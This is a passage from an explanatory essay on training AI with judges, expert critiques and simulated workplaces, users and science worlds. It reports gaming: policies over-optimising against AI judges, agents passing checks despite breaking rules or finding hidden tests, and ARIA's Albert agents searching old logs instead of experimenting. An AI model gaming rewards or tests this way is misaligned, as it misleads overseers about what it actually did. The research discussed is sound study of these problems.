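Even the unaided judge benefited from the expert, whose checks determined when to stop training. For the plans, updating the prompts did not improve on this baseline, and the headline figure of 35% is slightly lower than the baseline's 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions.

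They also tried using the critiques to rewrite the policy's instructions, without changing its parameters. This recovered none of the gap for the stories and 25% for the plans.

Fine-tuning worked much better but still took a lot of expert work. Fine-tuning on too few examples made the story judge agree with the expert less than before. The smaller version for the plans started with 3,000 expert critiques. Human experts would need 5,450 hours for that first batch, at the *GDPval* average of 109 minutes each.

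Choosing the examples more carefully didn't reduce this cost. Ye and Benton tried giving the prompt-writing model either the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most or those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most, but neither worked better than a random selection.

A PGR of 100% means that the strong model rated the results as highly as if it had scored every attempt itself. The stories or plans could still be better. The ceiling also depends partly on judgment, because Ye and Benton manually stopped the training on expert scores when the policy's answers became too repetitive. They ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied noticeably. The large difference between fine-tuning and prompting is probably real, but a difference of a few points, such as 35% against 39%, may not be.

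### Why prompt updates stopped helping

The first new rubric improved the stories, but later ones hardly did. By then the policy scored close to the judge's maximum even with a fresh rubric, so the scores did little to distinguish better stories from worse ones. After 350 training steps and a new round of feedback, the judge generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start.

Ye and Benton think that prompt changes influence the judge's verdicts less and less once the policy has trained against them. Adding an instruction to the rubric to penalise stories with a false emotional note doesn't give the judge the ability to recognise one. The expert's later critiques were probably about flaws of this kind, since the policy had already learned to avoid the ones the judge could detect.

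Putting graded stories in the prompt as examples usually worked even less well than rubrics. The exception was a version with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% of the gap but needed around 5,000 expert samples. The same approach didn't help with the experiment plans.

Fresh feedback did matter when the judge was fine-tuned on it. Ye and Benton used the fine-tuned judges from successive rounds to train new policies from scratch, one per judge. The first judge, which had seen only the original policy's stories, didn't recover the full gap, but the judges from the next two rounds did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training. The later judges agreed better after several hundred steps, when the policy was writing the kind of story they had been corrected on.

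### Why written reasons outperformed scores

One judge learned only to predict the expert's scores, without the written critiques. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuned version, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A judge that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores. Each recovered about 80% of the gap with the smallest amount of data.

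This is probably because many explanations fit the same score. Suppose the expert gives 45 to a story in which a character dies and later answers the telephone. If several other low-scoring stories happen to be in the first person, a judge given only the scores may learn to mark down first-person narration. A judge that is also given the expert's critique can learn to check whether events are consistent, which remains useful when the policy starts writing in a different style. This explanation fits the training results, in which each update sharply improved the score-only judge's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the improvement disappeared after a few hundred steps.

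The two judges also differed in format, since the score-only judge gave a number without first writing any reasoning. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiments usually produced worse policies. They were trained on a model's verdicts, with no signal about which reasons were right, whereas the fine-tuned judges in Ye and Benton's experiments were trained on an expert's reasons.

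Human critiques can serve the same purpose. A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a judge for how similar its critique is to a person's, but only when the verdict is also correct. This could make better use of expert time, since a specialist who has spent an hour studying an answer can usually explain the verdict in a few more minutes.

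Experts can also write the rubrics before training begins. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports promising results from a small number of prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, though it calls its comparison with other training data "suggestive rather than controlled".

### Testing a judge before using it

Training a policy to find out whether a judge is poor takes a lot of compute. Ye and Benton therefore measured how closely the judge's advantages, the part of its verdict that GRPO uses, match the expert's.

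Suppose the expert scores four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the judge scores them 80, 60, 70 and 50. Relative to the group averages, the expert's scores are +15, +5, −5 and −15, and the judge's are +15, −5, +5 and −15. The correlation is 0.8, because the judge only reverses the middle two. The advantage correlation is the average of this figure over many prompts:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{judge}} \mid x]}\right]$$

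Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $A$ an advantage and $\sigma$ a standard deviation.

The reason to expect this number to predict success is that a training step changes the probability of each answer roughly in proportion to the judge's advantage. Multiplying these changes by the expert's scores and adding them up gives the expected change in the expert's average score:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}]$$

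where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $R_{\text{expert}}$ the expert's score. If the judge tends to favour the answers the expert favours, the step should help.

The correlation was useful for choosing between judges built in the same way, and rubrics with a higher correlation usually led to better stories. The approximation was much less reliable as a forecast, and mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. This may be because quality can collapse suddenly, for instance when a policy starts writing incoherent or extremely long answers. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories became far too long and switched languages.

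The correlation also describes only the answers the policy currently writes, and it fell as training continued. A clean measurement needs about 1,000 expert grades, so human experts would struggle to repeat it often enough for it to serve as an early warning.

### From easier problems to harder ones

A few experts could support more training if they had to judge answers only to the easier problems. This requires easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning that what a model learns from easy problems also works on hard ones. A judge model is more likely to generalise this way than a policy, because checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it.

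*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained judges on competition maths problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then used them to score solutions to problems from the two hardest. The best policy trained this way solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier system trained on all five levels.

Most of that success came from the easier problems. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard levels. A policy trained only on easy problems, with their answer keys as the reward, reached 14.1% on the hard levels. That is about two problems short of the 14.9% result, since the test has roughly 270 hard problems. The judges were more useful for choosing among finished solutions. On programming problems, a judge trained on the introductory level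 picked the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of fully correct answers at the middle level from 3.3% to 10.7%.

Later research disagrees about how far models generalise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found generalisation from easy to hard examples "surprisingly strong" on school and college questions. It argued that even a developer who cares only about hard tasks can do better by buying easy examples, because hard ones cost more and contain more mistakes. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level did best on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes made the models worse.

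Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. A question's school grade, for example, was a poor predictor of its difficulty for a model. A developer who asks experts to judge only the easy cases may therefore pick cases that are easy for the experts, and the judge may learn less from them than expected.

The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that this kind of plain imitation didn't help with harder planning-type tasks. All the other methods tested did help, and GRPO worked best overall. Both studies tested models that answer questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about judges.

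*AdaPRA* (2026) is a closer test of judging, in which one agent supervises another's data science work. The supervising agent uses rubrics discovered on easy tasks, most of which involve tables of numbers. These rubrics raised performance by 6.5 percentage points on easy tasks and by 6.3 on hard ones, which included images, audio and molecules. The rubrics apparently describe failures general enough to recur in unfamiliar subjects. But the supervisor had to add rubrics for specialist knowledge, such as that a predicted time until an earthquake can't be negative. The results are therefore encouraging for general standards of good work, but less so for judgments that only a specialist can make. The supervisor also guided attempts in progress rather than supplying a training reward.

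All of these tasks have measurable outcomes, because researchers need them to check whether the generalisation worked. The methods may work less well on real non-verifiable tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) introduces datasets with problems that are likely in practice, including conspicuous features unrelated to the truth, unbalanced training examples and impossible questions. These problems significantly reduced the performance of easy-to-hard methods. Combining several models helped with some of the misleading features but didn't solve the problem. In real use there would be no correct labels to check against, so a failure might go unnoticed.

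### Human judgment with AI assistance

AI can also save experts time by handling the cases that are easy for it and helping with the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave 50 verdicts per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the majority.

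The AI was more accurate than the human raters overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of humans was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdicts when it was confident and gave the other 15% of the sentences to people.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Humans, by majority vote | 80.6% |
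| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted humans on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with assisted humans on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The effect of assistance depended on what raters saw. In the last row, they saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its conclusion. This evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On those the AI had judged wrongly, they did about as well as without help. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached about 85% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the ones it had judged wrongly. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people working with an AI that is usually right, also concludes that it is difficult to give them useful help.

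The evidence also stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters' unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

These raters were online workers without special training in checking facts. Specialists start with more skill, so they might gain less from the same help. Sending only low-confidence cases to people looks more promising for saving expert time, but it depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. An AI judge that confidently overrates a certain kind of research plan would never send those plans to an expert.

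### When the experts themselves are wrong

All these methods treat the expert's judgment as the standard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that for some important work this standard is itself unreliable. Their subject is a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, including the research used to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Their argument has four premises:

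1. Alignment research includes tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
2. Training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
3. Agents' errors are more closely related than those of human researchers, because the agents share parameters, data and training methods.
4. Researchers can't safely rely on trial and error to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

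Bowkis and colleagues illustrate flawed expert judgment with nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. In alignment research, experts might discover a similar mistake through a catastrophe.

The third premise matters because a safety assessment combines many results. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Reviewers could check every study carefully and still be far too confident.

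Ye and Benton's method would make this problem worse if the experts shared a blind spot. Suppose alignment researchers consistently overrate experiments that test a model's honesty by asking it direct questions. A few thousand critiques would teach the judge the same preference, which it would then apply to every rollout. The written reasons would help it copy the mistake more faithfully. The advantage correlation would be high and the PGR could reach 100%, since both measure agreement with the experts.

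Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, but neither is ready. Agents could train on related tasks that are easier to judge, but checking whether the skill carries over requires judging the harder task. Researchers could also break a difficult judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it until they reach a point that a person can settle. Some of the smaller judgments would still be difficult, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine conclusions whose errors are related.

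The objection doesn't apply to work that experts can judge well, and Ye and Benton limit their claim to such work. Even where experts are sometimes wrong, a method that needs a tenth as many judgments leaves time to make each one better. Several experts could criticise the same plan and discuss their written reasons, which a bare score doesn't provide. They could also test their judgments against results. Each of Haiku's plans describes an experiment that takes about a week, so a laboratory could run 50 of them in roughly one researcher-year and see whether it learned more from the highly rated ones. If it didn't, the experts could revise their critiques and the developers could update the judge.

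This reply is convincing for medicine, business and much ordinary research, where results eventually arrive and a mistake is usually survivable. It also applies to many small experiments within alignment research. It doesn't apply to the final judgment about whether a more capable system is safe to deploy, because no week-long experiment can settle that.

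## Simulated workplaces and simulated users

An expert who grades a plan has to predict whether it would work. A developer can avoid relying on that prediction by simulating a workplace, letting the policy do the job there, and basing the reward on the result. If the job is to refund a customer, a program can check whether the shop's database shows the right refund, so nobody needs to rate the conversation.

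A product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data, says in Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that reinforcement learning accounts for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is Scale's own estimate, and it covers all reinforcement learning, not only training in simulated workplaces.

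### One customer and one water bottle

A well-known simulated workplace comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who built an online shop and an airline to test customer-service agents. The shop has five parts:

- **Starting state:** a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can reach only through its tools.
- **Tools:** 15 functions, seven of which change the database.
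- **Policy document:** the shop's rules, such as allowing only one return or exchange for each delivered order.
- **Simulated customer:** a language model with private instructions about who it is and what it wants.
- **Final check:** a program that compares the database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for information it had to give.

In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only either the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. According to her instructions, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

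A good agent looks up the order and tells her that she can save $54.04 with the return or $41.64 with the exchange. Once she confirms, it calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. The simulated customer then ends the conversation, and the program computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is correct, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if both amounts appear in the agent's messages. The table shows some invented rollouts.

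| What the agent does | $r_{\text{action}}$ | $r_{\text{output}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, gets a yes, returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives both amounts, returns the bottle without asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets a yes and returns the bottle, but rounds to $54 and $42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts, exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program checks every part of this reward, so no AI judge can introduce errors. But the second agent gets the same reward as the first, even though it broke the shop's rule about getting confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent handled the conversation properly.

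### Office work that needs a judge

Other office tasks have parts that a program can't easily check. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks, internal websites, and colleagues the agent can message. In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form using the company's financial records. Two of the questions are ambiguous, so the agent has to ask the finance director, who is played by a language model.

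Getting all 16 answers on the form right earns 5 points, which a program can check against a key. Consulting Wong about the ambiguous questions earns another 3, which Xu and colleagues check with an AI judge. The final score is half the share of points earned, plus 0.5 for completing everything. An agent that gets every answer right scores 1 if it consulted Wong, but only 0.5 × 5/8, or 0.31, if it guessed the two ambiguous answers. About 29% of the company's tasks involve an AI judge, mostly for simple decisions that keyword matching couldn't handle.

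Grading for accounting tasks can rely much more on an AI judge. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the recruiting company Mercor that contains ten invented companies at the end of a month, when accountants reconcile the books. The files include deliberate contradictions for the agent to find. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics, which average 13.7 criteria. The AI judge reads the agent's final message and decides whether it meets each criterion.

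This judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 97.1% of 1,687 verdicts, which leaves 49 mistakes across 120 attempts. If a developer used the share of criteria met as a training reward, a single mistake would move the reward by about seven percentage points. In a group of 16 similar attempts, some of the reward differences that GRPO amplifies would come from the judge's mistakes. The judge also doesn't see the agent's steps, so it can check a total but not whether the agent calculated or guessed it.

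### How developers build a workplace

The most direct way to simulate a workplace is to copy its software. Xu and colleagues used open-source programs similar to Google Drive and Slack, which a developer can run privately and reset after each attempt. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes stricter checks. Its software compares each rebuilt company with a list of file fingerprints, so that every agent starts from the same state. It also logs every change the agent makes and replays the log to check the result. Copying takes a lot of work, though. Kantrowitz says that trainers working on a banking website have to prepare for almost every step a user could take.

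A language model can also invent the organisation and its tasks. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), one invented AI laboratory allows its staff to compare training runs only if the runs used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the correct decision is to promote Run A, the best of the comparable runs. Code derives the correct decision from the rule. The agent receives the evidence and its colleagues' request, but not the answer.

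Some generated tasks have no single answer that code could compute. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes an invented company whose manager wants three sets of accounts reconciled. The agent gets 35 files, some of which lack the evidence needed to explain a difference, and it has to identify what is missing. It is scored against a hidden 13-criterion rubric. Patronus AI's *Introducing Generative Simulators* proposes generating the tasks, tools and reward together, and making them harder as the agent improves. Patronus sells training environments, and its announcement gives no training results.

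Tools can be simulated too. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reduces personal apps to creating, reading, updating and deleting entries in a structured file. The file really changes, but AI judges decide whether the changes complete the task. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to generate the office software's response to each action. This avoids having to program the software, but a mistaken response may teach the policy something false about how the software works.

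Finally, developers can take tasks from records of real use. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, recommends starting from logs of deployed agents because they show what users ask for. The logs rarely contain the right answers, so he suggests working backwards from something finished, which lets the developer know that a solution exists. For example, a developer can remove a feature from a working program and ask the policy to restore it, or plant an answer in a simulated application and ask the policy to find it.

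Real records can also cause problems. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Any simulator may also have flaws that a policy can exploit, and it may not be fully isolated from real systems.

### Why the same task has to be repeatable

Developers use simulations because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In a live shop, the first agent to return Mei Davis's water bottle would use up the order's only return, so the other 15 agents in the group would face a different task. In a simulation, each agent gets its own copy of the shop.

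Dwarkesh Patel calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. He argues that being grindable matters as much as having a checkable result, because current models learn little from each attempt. Ordering from Amazon is easy to check but not grindable, and Patel thinks this helps explain why AI progressed more slowly at operating websites and applications than at coding.

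This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from others. Patel also mentions that high-quality training data combining text and images is scarcer, and that video quickly fills a model's context window. He expects the obstacle to shrink once AI can write accurate copies of applications, and writing those copies would also be useful coding practice for the AI.

Patel is more pessimistic about training AI to win court cases, build companies and run election campaigns. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. A simulated election would need voters who respond as real ones do. AI companies are betting that skills learned from many repeatable tasks will carry over to such work, but Patel considers this an open question.

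He would rather have models learn from the work they do for users. Brown's proposal partly does this, since it turns mistakes in deployment into new training tasks. But a log records only what happened after the action the agent took. The developer still needs a simulator or a judge to find out what another action would have led to.

### Someone still defines success

The final check in *τ-bench* looks objective because people made the judgments beforehand. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one database outcome was possible, and they ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. This makes the reward reliable but excludes situations where two outcomes are defensible. Brown asks what it would mean to handle a refund well. A generous agent and a strict one might both be reasonable, and the company has to decide which it wants.

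An expert has to write each task and its rubric only once, as with a reference answer, but must anticipate what the attempts will look like.

A definition of success can be too narrow or too loose. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long Horizon Work*, warns that a judge comparing attempts with a single reference solution may reject other good approaches, and that a judge checking only the result may reward an agent that found the hidden tests. Garg, whose company Theta Software builds training environments, therefore recommends checking both the steps and the final state. If the task is to repair a website, the judge should check that the site is running, because a logged request to restart it doesn't prove that the restart worked.

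### Customers who are too easy to serve

The simulated customer also affects the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in *τ-bench* and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

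Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once. A person might open by saying that she needs help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated customer gives her full name, email address, order number and order date. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. A policy that trains with such customers gets little practice at drawing out missing information or calming angry customers.

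A developer could see the reward rise normally while the policy trains with an unrealistic simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that simulated users' most common failure has almost no effect on the agent's reward, and it notes that researchers already use simulated users in reinforcement learning.

Using a better model doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't consistently more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored lower than most of the others. In a small test, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some behaviours became less realistic, although others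 improved.

Nor can a developer simply subtract a fixed amount from the simulated success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate as an agent from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. Results for the US participants differed from the simulation in both directions:

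| Tasks, by success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

Part of the first difference is probably chance, because the researchers ran each task only five times with simulated customers, and an agent can fail all five attempts at a task it sometimes completes. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second. The agent also succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a simulation with one kind of customer would not reveal.

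Simulated users aren't always the main source of error. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a simulation of financial work, two experts reviewed 60 failed sessions. They blamed the agent for 53, the simulated user for three and the automatic grading for four. But a review of failures misses sessions that succeeded only because the simulated user was too helpful. *RealCLI* (2026) checks every statement by the simulated user against its script, for example to see whether it invented a new demand. This catches departures from the script, but the script itself may describe an unusually cooperative person.

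### When the final state is right and the work is poor

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged that it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations to which the program gave a reward of 0, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

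The program may be right in some of these cases. A customer can't see whether the refund went to the right card, and may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. Later audits also found errors in some of the tasks. Still, a reward that barely varies with the quality of the service can't improve it much.

Checking more than the final state would help. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) checks only the final state, for simplicity and comparability, but acknowledges that this overlooks efficiency and interaction quality. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), another test, ToolSandbox, also checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events. Such a check could penalise the agent that returned Mei Davis's bottle without asking, but someone has to think of each forbidden event in advance.

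### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

The most detailed comparison of an automatic check with professional judgment comes from software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to their three open-source projects. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR submitted only changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

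METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary even among experts. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Many of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

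METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a review. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated tools. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This would be a clear example of drift, but METR considers the evidence weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release. The study shows that the tests miss much of what maintainers want, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show that training on the tests widened the gap.

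### Does the skill carry over?

Training in one simulated workplace can improve performance in others. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated the support desk of a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. They work for Surge AI, which builds such environments. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Experts wrote the rubrics, and an AI judge scored the model's final response. After one pass through the tasks, they tested the model on new tasks from the same shop and on tests built by other groups.

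| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service at another simulated shop (τ²-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Calling several software functions at once (BFCL) | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The Toolathlon result is the most encouraging, because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with computer parts. The model completed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. So it seems to have learned some general habits, such as working through several steps in the right order.

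Mehta and colleagues credit the gains to the realism and variety of their environment, but they didn't train a second model in a simpler one to test this. The gains also don't show how the model would do in a real office. τ²-Bench uses simulated customers, so the model could have improved there partly by getting better at dealing with simulated customers.

Training may not require an exact copy of a real workplace. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, a policy trained on office software that a language model simulated. Its score on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, rose from 57.8 to about 64.7 on tasks involving two applications and from 27.3 to 34.5 on those involving three. On the three-application tasks, it did better than a policy trained in OfficeBench's actual environment, but that environment is also a simplified office that researchers built for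 testing.

A more direct test would give people both versions of a model, from before and after training, without telling them which is which. For comparing agents, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend running most of the tests with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set to see whether the conclusions hold. This needn't be very expensive, since a developer could detect an improvement of around six percentage points with about 500 conversations for each version, roughly as many as Zhou and colleagues collected. Participants playing customers may be more patient than people with real money at stake, so the developer would eventually need a trial with actual customers as well.

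## Simulated worlds with an answer known to the designer

In a simulated office, a program can check a refund because the designer decided beforehand which refund is correct. The same approach could work for research. The designer invents a world with its own laws and asks the policy to discover them by experiment. A program can then compare the policy's conclusions with the true laws, so no expert has to judge whether the research looks promising.

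Towell, in *Science as Verifiable Search*, gives the main reasons for optimism. An experiment that takes months in a laboratory can take milliseconds in a simulation, so a policy can guess and test millions of times. A program can also generate a new world for every task, so the policy has to learn how to find the laws instead of memorising them. It is much less clear whether this skill is useful outside simulations.

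### One hidden law and three measurements

Suppose a world contains a fixed object that pulls on a small probe, and the designer sets the pull to 12 divided by the distance. Real gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so a policy that relies on its training data will use the wrong law. The policy may measure the pull three times, at any distances except 3 and 6, and must then predict the pull at those two distances. The reward is 1 if both predictions are within 10% of the true values (4 and 2), and 0 otherwise.

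| What the policy does | Predictions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at distance 1 three times, gets 12 each time, assumes real gravity | 1.33 and 0.33 | 0 |
| Measures at 2 and 4, gets 6 and 3, suspects the true law, confirms it at 12 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| Measures at 2, 4 and 8, joins the readings with straight lines | 4.5 and 2.25 | 0 |
| Measures once at 2, gets 6, guesses the true law | 4 and 2 | 1 |

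GRPO gives the careful rollout and the lucky one the same advantage of +1. Luck matters less over many worlds. If ten laws are equally common in training, a policy that always guesses the same law is right one time in ten, while one that tests its guesses is right nearly every time.

The straight lines miss by 12.5%, so with a tolerance of 15% they would have earned the full reward without using the law. At distance 24, however, extending the last line gives a pull of −4.5, while the true pull is 0.5. Predictions far from the measurements therefore better show whether the policy has found the law or only fitted a curve.

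### Making the score hard to fake

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 worlds of this kind, with features such as invisible particles and forces that periodically reverse. An agent chooses where to place particles and their starting speeds, then receives slightly noisy records of their paths. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a program that predicts new paths and a written explanation. The agent passes only if the predictions are accurate and an AI judge gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1, using a rubric that people wrote for that world.

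Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models tested, passing 11 worlds in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only eight. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settles on a law early and then adjusts its numbers instead of rethinking it. A reward for prediction alone would encourage this. Rewarding the explanation as well means using an AI judge and a rubric again, although here whoever writes the rubric knows the right answer, which nobody does for a real research plan.

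In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) checks each world for shortcuts before using it. The suite has 27 families of tasks, from finding a counterfeit coin to chemistry, at 178 levels of difficulty. A level qualifies only if, on 64 trial instances, a script that draws all the right inferences succeeds at least 75% of the time, the most plausible script that skips the reasoning succeeds at most 25% of the time, and scripts for particular shortcuts succeed at most 35% of the time. The agent also sees the complete scoring rule, so it can't fail because of an unstated condition.

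These checks also showed that tasks can reward different skills even when they all involve experiments and a hidden answer. In some tasks about telling mechanisms apart, the scripted reasoner solved 98–100% of instances by running every allowed experiment in a fixed order, so the difficulty lies in analysing the results. In tasks about inferring a rule, the same approach solved only 2–28%, so the choice of experiments matters. A developer who wants to train that choice would need the rule-inference tasks.

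Newer models already solve many of these worlds. In a small trial, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the harder levels. It did worse on long investigations, which have eight or more stages that each depend on earlier conclusions. It solved 8 of 14 of these, while the scripted reasoner solved 13.

### Albert in five invented worlds

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a system called Albert to test whether current models can discover laws they have never read about. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has three to six simulated instruments and about five rules, none of which resembles how things behave on Earth.

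Albert divides the work among copies of a language model. One makes initial observations. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. A fifth summarises the records when they get too long. The cycle repeats until the copy in charge decides it has found all the rules or 24 hours have passed.

The results varied a lot by subject. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Models can evidently discover some unfamiliar rules in a simulation, and scores rose steeply over the six months before the test.

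Albert measures reasoning, and ARIA didn't train any model on the scores. The scoring would need to change before anyone did. Gemini and GPT models vote on which rules a submitted theory contains, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong rules. A policy in training could therefore list 50 possible rules and get credit for the few that are true. The published score also uses the best of three runs in each world, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do but less informative about what it usually does.

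ARIA also ran into reward hacking without any training. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. An old log is good evidence for someone who just wants the answer, but if finding it earned a reward, training would teach the policy to search for logs.

### Sim2Reason: training on a physics simulator

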